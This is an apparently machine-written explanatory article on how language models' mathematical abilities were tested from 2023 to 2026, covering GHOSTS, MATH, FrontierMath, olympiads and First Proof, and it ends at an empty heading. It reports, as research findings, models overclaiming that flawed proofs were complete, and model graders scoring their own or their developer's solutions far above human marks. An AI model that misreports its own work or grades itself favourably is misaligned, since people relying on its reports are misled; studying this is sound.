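# Language models and research mathematics since 2023: what changed, and which early criticisms still hold

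## What counts as mathematical ability, and where models stood in 2023

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Developers build them to handle all kinds of text, and mathematics soon became one of the main ways of testing them. In early 2023 the best-known models made mistakes in school algebra and failed nearly every olympiad problem that researchers gave them. By the end of 2026 their successors had settled questions that had been open for decades. In between, critics drew conclusions from the early failures about what such programs could ever do. Whether those conclusions hold depends a good deal on which mathematical ability a critic had in mind and what the early tests measured.

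### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4, the company's leading model that year, this way. Developers then train such a model further, for instance on people's judgements of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. This further training hardly changed GPT-4's exam results, and OpenAI concluded that the model's skill at exams came mainly from learning to predict text.

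A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes on the way to an answer. In 2023 users often had to ask for one, with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. In mathematics, this training can mean rewarding the model whenever its final answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style work, credits OpenAI's o1, from 2024, with making the term "reasoning model" widely known. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by large-scale reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The model still developed behaviors such as going back over a step and verifying it, though its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed several languages.

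The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube", then gave a justification for each line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

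According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the two kinds of model hardly differ in internal structure. Developers changed the training and let the newer models spend more computation on each answer. All the 2023 results below come from models that predate these changes.

### Four abilities

People who ask whether a program can "do mathematics" may mean any of at least four abilities, and a program can have one without the others.

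School tests mostly measure the ability to compute an answer. For example, a test might ask students to write 0.545454… as a fraction in lowest terms. If x is the number, then 100x − x = 54, so x = 54/99 = 6/11. A person or a program can grade this by checking only the last line, which makes it easy to run such tests by the thousand.

Writing a proof means showing that a statement holds in every case. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even because any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are integers, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1). Examples such as 3 + 5 = 8 would not prove this, however many there were. The grader has to read every step of a proof, because one with a gap can look much like a sound one.

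An open problem is a question that nobody has answered yet. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it always takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. The question remained open until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can check this equation, but it was hard to find, and nobody knew beforehand whether such an equation existed. Exam candidates never face that uncertainty, because the examiner has already solved the problem.

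Building theory covers posing questions, making definitions and explaining why results hold. For example, mathematicians do not define 1 as a prime number, although its only divisor is 1. If they did, 6 could be factored into primes as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 splits into primes in just one way would need an awkward exception. Mathematicians choose a definition and judge it by how well the resulting theory works, because no calculation shows which definition is right.

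A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. Lean is the most widely used such language in current mathematics, and its shared library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that new proofs can use. To write the argument about odd numbers in Lean, a person must define "odd" exactly and justify steps as small as regrouping terms. The software then accepts or rejects the proof. Most tests of chatbots in 2023 used ordinary mathematical prose, so grading depended on human readers or on comparing final answers.

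### The GHOSTS study

The most detailed early examination of proof writing came from Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*. Large collections of formal proofs already existed, but tests in ordinary language either stopped at elementary mathematics or were very small. The team therefore put together 709 prompts in six groups, and took letters from the groups' names to form the name of the dataset, GHOSTS:

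- Grad-Text: 130 exercises from textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability for advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students
- Holes-in-Proofs: 162 proofs with a step missing, for the model to fill in
- Olympiad-Problem-Solving: 101 problems from a well-known training book for competitions
- Symbolic-Integration: 100 integrals
- MATH: 138 problems from a larger dataset of the same name, which consists of high-school competition problems with short answers
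- Search-Engine-Aspects: 78 requests to state a definition, to name an object from its description, or to outline the proof of a famous theorem

The authors marked the answers themselves on a scale from 1 to 5, with the more senior mathematicians among them taking the harder prompts. An answer about the wrong subject got a 1. They illustrated the other scores with questions about prime divisors. For 111, whose prime divisors are 3 and 37, "8 and 6" scores 2 and "3 and 6" scores 3. For 222, "3 and 37" scores 4 because it leaves out the 2. Only a completely correct answer scores 5. Since a wholly wrong answer on the right subject still gets a 2, the authors set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5.

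The 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 3.20 on GHOSTS. *GPTEval*, a survey of early assessments (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), noted that ChatGPT reached the pass mark on only 6 of the 17 GHOSTS files. OpenAI announced "improved factuality and mathematical capabilities" for the 30 January version, which averaged 3.29. The average barely changed, but many individual marks did. Both versions earned about the same number of 4s, but fewer than half of these were on the same prompts. A screenshot of ChatGPT failing one problem was therefore weak evidence of how it would perform even three weeks later.

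ChatGPT did worst on the olympiad problems. Three quarters of its answers earned a 2, one earned a 4, and none earned a 5. It often tried a proof by induction where the book's solution was quite different, and in puzzles about recolouring a chessboard it sometimes changed 5 squares where the task required 32. It also did badly on the integrals, averaging 2.51. For example, it gave the integral of x²/2 as x³/3 + C instead of x³/6 + C. An earlier neural network, built only for such problems, had solved nearly all of a comparable set.

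Some of the textbook answers had errors that a careful student would notice on rereading. One exercise asks for a function that is continuous at exactly one point. ChatGPT gave the function equal to x² everywhere except at 0, where it equals 1, and said it was continuous only at 0. In fact, this function is continuous everywhere except at 0. Frieder and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT almost never expressed doubt, even when its answer was completely wrong. It did best at naming a mathematical object from a description, with an average score of 4.30. Frieder and colleagues recommended it mainly as a kind of search engine for people able to judge the output.

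Within months, GPT-4 did much better. The team tested it on 170 of the prompts, ten from each file, chosen so that ChatGPT's marks on the ten had the same average and spread as on the whole file. GPT-4 averaged 4.15. The share of perfect answers almost doubled, and the share of 1s and 2s roughly halved. It passed every file except two, the olympiad problems and a chapter from a graduate textbook on functional analysis. Ten prompts are too few to judge it reliably on any one file, but a rise of nearly a full point over 170 prompts is unlikely to be luck. The team judged GPT-4 good enough to help with undergraduate mathematics but still well below the level of a graduate student.

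GHOSTS covers computing, proving, and a good deal of recall. It contains no open problems or theory-building tasks, so any conclusion about those abilities has to be extrapolated from its results.

### GPT-4's scores in 2023

OpenAI reported uneven results for GPT-4 on simulated exams. It scored 700 out of 800 in SAT Math, part of the American college admission test, and 4 out of 5 in AP Calculus BC, a university-level course taught in schools. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a competition for younger secondary pupils, which was lower than the older GPT-3.5, and 60 on the AMC 12, the version for older pupils. GPT-4 also solved 92.0% of the problems in GSM-8K, a set of primary-school word problems, but OpenAI had included some of that dataset's training questions in GPT-4's training data, so the score is a poor guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar problems.

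The most quoted score was on the full MATH dataset, which has 12,500 competition problems in seven subject areas. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite OpenAI's figure of 42.5% for GPT-4 with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. They reached 50.4% by putting longer, more complex worked examples in the prompt. They then gave each answer back to the model as a hint ("the answer is near to …") and repeated the question until two answers in a row agreed, which raised the score to 53.9%.

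A few months later, in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It solved 69.7% of the problems with no special prompt. They next asked it to check each answer with another program and correct the solution if the check failed. Finally, they had it solve each problem 16 times and chose the answer by a vote that gave more weight to answers that had passed their checks.

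| How the researchers ran GPT-4 | Share of MATH solved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain-of-thought prompt | 42.5% | OpenAI's figure, in Zheng and colleagues |
| Intricate worked examples in the prompt | 50.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| The same, with earlier answers as hints | 53.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Free use of program code | 69.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| The same, with a check by code | 73.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
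| The same, with a weighted vote over 16 attempts | 84.3% | Zhou and colleagues |

The last three rows are for a newer version of the model, so the prompts and tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, in the summer of 2023 someone could truthfully have reported GPT-4's score on MATH as 42% or 84%. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the prompts, tools and computing time that draw out what a model can do. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warned in *GPT-Fathom* that published comparisons often mixed scores from different settings.

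Scores also depend on the choice of problems. With the intricate prompt, GPT-4 solved 71.6% of the prealgebra problems in MATH but only 23.4% of the intermediate algebra problems. In the GHOSTS study, it earned full marks on 70% of forty MATH problems. This is consistent with the 42.5% because the forty came from only four of the seven subject areas, including the two in which GPT-4 was strongest.

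Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that the best models "still regularly produce logical mistakes". Training on human feedback about each step of a solution gave them a model that solved 78% of a representative part of the MATH test.

### Three kinds of criticism

The criticism that language models are bad at mathematics may be based on a test of a particular program. ChatGPT earned no full marks on 101 olympiad problems in January 2023, for example, and that remains true of that program even if later ones do better. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-4 on a set of science and mathematics problems with Scott Aaronson in 2023, gave the same problems to an early version of o1 a year later. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) reports that on one group of 32 problems, GPT-4 had got 10 right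 with a tool for running code and scored about 8 with the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. The newer model got 24 right and failed on the other 8. Anyone who cites the 2023 result as a description of current models would need to run the test again.

Other critics infer from such failures that a whole class of systems must fail. This inference needs a premise connecting the one model to the class, and a single success within the class can refute it if the critic has defined the class clearly. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues described a common view that larger models alone would not overcome the weakness in reasoning. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 does not refute that view, because OpenAI changed the training, and possibly other things, between the two models. A claim that no network with GPT-4's structure could solve a hard problem by reasoning is easier to refute, since reasoning models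 have much the same structure.

Mao and colleagues describe a university computer science exam on which GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, just above the student average of 23.9. Bordt and von Luxburg, who set the exam, argued that passing it did not show comprehension, because many of the topics were well documented online. That objection can be partly tested with an exam on material that appears nowhere online. A critic who would still deny understanding after a perfect score on that exam is making a claim about what understanding is, and needs to support it with something other than test results.

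Critics of language models in mathematics have mainly argued that errors multiply with every step of a long derivation, and that models only reproduce their training data, cannot check their own work, and do not understand or create mathematics.

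## Problems with a checkable answer, from school tests to FrontierMath

Much of what people know about the speed of progress comes from final-answer benchmarks, which grade only the answer. GSM8K, MATH, AIME and FrontierMath have been especially prominent since 2023. By the end of 2026 all four were saturated, meaning that the leading models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

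### School and competition tests

GSM8K has about 8,500 primary-school word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the pupil must find the total, 48 + 24 = 72. GPT-3.5 solved 57.1% of the test questions. GPT-4 solved 92.0%, which left little room for comparing later models.

In one of the easier problems in the MATH dataset, Tom has a red marble, a green marble, a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different pairs he can pick. Six pairs have two colours and one pair is all yellow, so the answer is 7. When MATH came out in 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. GPT-4 solved 42.5% with an ordinary prompt in 2023, and OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 in September 2024.

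The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is the next round for pupils who do well in the AMC competitions. Each paper has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The first question of a 2025 paper asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70.

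OpenAI used the AIME to present o1 because its leading models already did too well on GSM8K and MATH. On the 2024 exams, the older GPT-4o averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt at each question and 83% when OpenAI counted the most common answer from 64 attempts. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had answered every question on the 2025 exams correctly.

### How FrontierMath works

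Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath to last longer. It worked with more than 60 mathematicians on unpublished problems, which makes contamination (the presence of a problem or its solution in a model's training data) less likely. The Chinese technology site 量子位 (2026) compares Tier 1 roughly to hard undergraduate or olympiad questions, Tier 2 to advanced graduate study, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of an early doctorate (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. Most of its contributors are professors or postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field and condensed the result into one question.

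According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can write and run short Python programs while it works, and can use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At the end it submits a small program that returns the answer. It scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its explanation.

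One of the sample problems from 2024 asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) breaks up into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The line x = y is one of the pieces for any polynomial. Further conditions fix the coefficients, and the answer is the value of p at 19, which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179, a number nobody would guess by chance.

Epoch AI has made 12 problems public and normally reports scores on the others. It lets models search the web in some of its tests. Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that it allows this because the problems are not online and looking up papers is a fair way to work.

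OpenAI, however, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of the private problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, in March 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI held back the other problems and solutions.

If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the problems the company could see. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a few weeks earlier GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of OpenAI's 28 Tier 4 problems and 10 of the other 20. With groups this small, a modest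 advantage could go undetected. But a high score does not depend on OpenAI's access, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 88% on Tier 4 without it.

### Solved once and solved reliably

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of its problems. The next month, OpenAI announced a score of more than 25% for o3, a then-unreleased reasoning model. Epoch AI measured only about 10% in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, which notes that the December score came from a prerelease version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used more computing time or a stronger harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and a budget). It also says that OpenAI and Epoch may have used different problem sets, one of 180 problems and the other of 290.

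Even with the same model and problems, the score depends on how many attempts count. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has ten problems. A model always solves four of them, has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of another four, and never solves the last two. If the attempts are independent, its expected score is 44% on pass@1 and about 66% on pass@10.

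- On one attempt at each problem it gets 4 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.4 right on average, so pass@1 is 44%.
- In ten attempts, it has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of solving any given one of the four uncertain problems at least once. It therefore solves about 4 + 4 × 0.65 = 6.6 problems, and pass@10 is 66%.
- In a hundred attempts it will almost certainly solve all four, so pass@100 is about 80%. Further attempts add nothing.

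Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports a similar flattening over 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Across all of Epoch AI's runs of all models, the share of problems solved at least once rose to 57%.

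Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who has one problem and no way to check the answer. The higher figure is more useful to someone who can recognise a right answer among many wrong ones. It may also give some idea of what later models will do reliably, since a model that solves a problem even once has found a way to the answer. This holds only where lucky guesses are rare, which is not the case on a multiple-choice test with five options, where 32 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

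### Right answers without a proof

A model is unlikely to guess a FrontierMath answer by luck, but it can still reach the answer without proving that it is right. In the problem about the polynomial of degree 19, a solver may remember that the Chebyshev polynomials, a well-known family, have curves that break up in the required way. After a small rescaling, the solver can easily calculate the value at 19 by starting with 2 and 19, then repeatedly multiplying the latest number by 19 and subtracting the one before it. This gives 359, then 6,802, and the answer after sixteen more steps. The solver can skip the hard part, which is showing that no other polynomial would do, because the question already implies that there is only one.

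Several mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems found gaps of this kind when they read the models' solutions. Models had solved three of the problems when Tier 4 came out, and according to 量子位 those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not fully justified. Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had solved two of his problems by numerical shortcuts he had not intended, although Epoch AI reports that the solutions were valid. The number theorist Ken Ono was mostly pleased with a solution to his problem but thought its explanation lacked some rigour. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem partly by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. This is a legitimate way to do research, but it meant the model could skip much of the work the problem was meant to test.

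An unproved assumption can also lead to a wrong answer. One author told Epoch AI that models failed on his problem because they took a plausible step for granted. He had needed to prove that step in his own research, and thought that trying to prove it might have shown the models that the truth was more subtle.

The scores still have some value. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, a low-dimensional topologist, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. But a FrontierMath score measures how often a model finds the right answer, and a mathematician who wants a theorem would also need to read the argument.

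### The 2026 audit

FrontierMath contained many errors. OpenAI noticed more of them than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位, and Epoch AI began its own review. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 first looked for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked them. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June, having found errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, corrected 135 and removed 12. That left 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

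Such errors tend to lower scores. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, and a misprint in the question can make the intended answer impossible to reach. Epoch AI had already found in January 2026 that its marking program had rejected correct answers from five model configurations on a Tier 4 problem. If a third of the problems really had fatal errors, and each one lost the solver a point, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67% on the first version.

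The audit also weakens Epoch AI's earlier conclusion about what models could not do. In October 2025, Epoch AI allowed for an error rate of 10% and estimated that the models of the time probably could not solve a further 20% of the problems. Since the audit found errors in 42%, the models may have failed on some of that 20% only because the question or the answer key was wrong.

Scores from versions 1 and 2 of FrontierMath are not directly comparable, because version 2 corrected answer keys and removed bad problems. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 in March 2026, on version 1, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about 75% on version 2. Some of that increase came from the changes to the benchmark, and measuring how much would require running the same model on both versions. Even the version 1 scores are not perfectly comparable with each other, because Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold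 in November 2025 and reran only some of the models.

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's results for Fable 5 on the new version of FrontierMath. It contrasts them with a score below 10% on Tier 4 for the same company's Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, but does not specify which version of the benchmark that score comes from. The most recent scores in the table below are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model.

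| When | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Leading models | under 2% | – | 1 | 量子位 |
| April 2025 | o3 | about 10% | – | 1 | TechRepublic |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | 1 | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | 1 | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | 1 | Epoch AI |
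| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | 2 | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0% | 2 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 87.8% | 2 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | 2 | OpenAI |

Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers. One problem is worth 2.4 points, which is the gap between the 87.8% that OpenAI lists for Fable 5 and the 90.2% that 量子位 gives. On 12 September 2026, 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that this time the model's solution was quite close to his own.

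### New questions from research papers

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in spring 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop in Leipzig. Each question had to build on published research and have a single answer that was hard to guess. Contributors first tried each question on five current models and could submit it only if at least two of them failed. One question is how many arrangements of the numbers 1 to 20 have exactly 30 pairs in the wrong order and contain no four numbers, read from left to right, in the same relative order as 1324 or 2314.

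In May the best model, GPT-5.5, answered 44 of the 100 questions correctly in one attempt, and there were 41 questions that no model answered correctly. In September GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each answered 91. By then only one question remained that no model had answered in any round. Stump and colleagues concluded that exercise-style questions based on public research had reached their limits as a test of the best models, although they still separated the weaker ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, answered 41 in September.

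The rise from 44 to 91 overstates how much the models themselves improved. The contributors had selected questions that the May models found hard, which lowered those models' scores. The September models could also search the web and run programs, which the May models could not. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 90 questions with a tool for running code but only 68 without it, at a slightly lower effort setting. The questions, though not the answers, had also been public since June. Even so, by early June GPT-5.5 Pro, using web search and code, had answered 88 of the questions at least once in three attempts, so within weeks of the workshop the questions could measure little further improvement.

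The Leipzig results also show how many more questions a model can solve with repeated attempts. When the organisers had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt every question 20 times, 15% of its attempts were correct, but it solved 44 questions at least once. With 20 attempts, weaker models had solved two of the four questions in May that every model missed in September.

MathArena, a testing platform run mainly from ETH Zurich, tries to stay ahead of the models by replacing its questions. It began with competition problems, which it has since retired. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes its current final-answer test, ArXivMath, which draws new questions from recent papers and normally drops each monthly set after three months. Models can run programs but cannot use the internet, where they might find the source paper. In August 2026 the team made the test harder by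 favouring questions that had been open until the paper appeared. Of the 57 questions in that month's set, 25 came from papers that had resolved an open problem.

The best model's expected score across MathArena's three research tests, which also cover false claims and formal proofs, rose in about a year from just under 20% for GPT-5 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. On the August questions, GPT-6.1 Sol labelled all its wrong final answers as guesses, whereas in early 2023 ChatGPT almost never expressed doubt.

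According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that new tests would have to give up at least one of four features: being text-only, being short, being easy to grade, and being something human experts do better than models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used 68 problems that no human had solved, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them.

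## Written proofs, from olympiad papers to unpublished research lemmas

In early 2025, models were much better at producing the right answer than at proving it correct. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Students qualify for this competition partly through the AIME and earn marks for complete written proofs.

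### The 2025 USA olympiad

Problem 5 shows how much easier it can be to find an answer than to prove it. In Pascal's triangle, each number is the sum of the two above it. Candidates must find every positive whole number k for which the average of the kth powers of the numbers in every row is a whole number. The row 1, 2, 1 gives an average of (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is whole only when k is even, so this row rules out all odd k. For k = 2, the row 1, 3, 3, 1 gives 20/4 = 5 and the row 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 gives 70/5 = 14. After a few more rows, a candidate will guess that every even k works, which is correct and would earn full marks on a final-answer test. The hard part is proving it for every even k and every row. None of the eleven models that Petrov and colleagues tested averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

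Each of the four graders had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the last stage of selection for one. Because the USA olympiad publishes no official marking scheme, they wrote one from solutions they had checked. Each model tried each problem four times, and two graders marked each solution, giving partial credit for real progress.

A version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the olympiad had the best average, 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. One of those models, o1-pro, scored 1.2 and cost $228 to run. The leading models got most of their points from problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

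The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know it. However, o3 admitted failure in two of its attempts at problem 2. The graders most often found logical errors, such as a step that did not follow or a crucial step that the model called trivial. Models also assumed that patterns in small cases held in general, and many repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Most were good at algebra and arithmetic.

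Petrov and colleagues blamed some of the errors on training that rewards final answers. Developers usually have a model put its answer in a box so that a program can find it. On problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then put only 2 in the box.

The team also had models grade the solutions, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders had given them 0.9. o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. Proof tests of this kind therefore still needed expert human graders in 2025, which is a large part of why they stayed small.

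### The International Mathematical Olympiad

IMO contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Google DeepMind ran two systems on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof worked in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked in a specialized geometry language. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the olympiad's rules.

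The conditions differed from those of a human contestant. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research* that experts first translated the problems into the systems' formal languages, and that some solutions took days of computing. Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, so a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem.

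Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had scored 35 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Both solved five problems completely and missed the sixth. IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. Neither model had been released, which partly explains why they scored so much higher than models had on the USA olympiad four months earlier. When MathArena gave the same IMO problems to publicly available models, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points.

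In 2026 models reached full marks on the IMO, so it is now saturated too. Olympiad problems are also unusual mathematics, because setters choose problems with short solutions that use only school-level theory, and because thousands of similar problems with solutions are available for training.

### First Proof and its first batch

Mathematicians spend much of their time proving lemmas, the smaller results needed to prove a larger one. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) turned ten of these into a test called *First Proof*. The eleven mathematicians took the questions from their own research, in fields from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. They had solved each one in about five pages and had never put the solution online. In February 2026 they published the questions with encrypted answers, then released the decryption key about a week later.

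The setters had tested roughly 20 candidate questions on the best public models of the time, including GPT-5.2 Pro. They reported that the models, given one attempt and no hints, struggled with many of the final ten, and that they could probably have got better answers by continuing the conversation.

OpenAI then ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct. It had initially counted a sixth but withdrew it after outside mathematicians examined the argument. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts it consulted judged six solutions by its agent Aletheia correct, although they disagreed about one of the six.

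Neither figure is an official score, since the setters did not grade anyone's solutions. OpenAI also acknowledged "limited human supervision", in which its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that this broke the project's rules. Such a suggestion can keep a model from pursuing an approach that fails, so it is hard to say how many problems it would have solved alone.

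### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One entrant was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses built by academic teams: ProofCouncil, mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus; the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

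Thirty experts refereed the solutions in June 2026, most of them over two days at Harvard. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Revisions were minor if a referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the errors without a second check. A correct proof could not fail because of bad writing or missing citations.

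| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor revisions | minor revisions | minor revisions | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor revisions | minor revisions | minor revisions | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor revisions | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
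| 6. Lattice theory | no submission | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor revisions | flawless | minor revisions |
| 8. Matroids | reject | major revisions | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor revisions | minor revisions | minor revisions | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major revisions | reject | major revisions | reject |
| **Passed** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
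| **Cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | about $1,014 |

Together, the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed on more than six. ProofCouncil passed on six. It submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors connecting to OpenAI's servers, and the editors thought it would plausibly have solved that one too. This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as "six or seven". Of the 39 solutions they submitted, 17 passed, or 44%. To get seven good proofs, a user would have had to run several systems, at a cost of thousands of dollars, and then find experts to pick out the sound solutions.

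The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. Each system ran only once, so chance may have hidden a benefit. ProofCouncil did pass two problems that ChatGPT failed. Software problems may partly explain Momus's low score, since its team found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four calls to the model.

The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the models could solve it. Problem 6 had taken its two authors four or five months of serious effort, yet two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth had solved problem 4 as a postdoctoral researcher in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it, but no system made substantial progress towards the full result. All four systems solved problem 7, whose authors had found a counterexample within hours.

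### What the referees found

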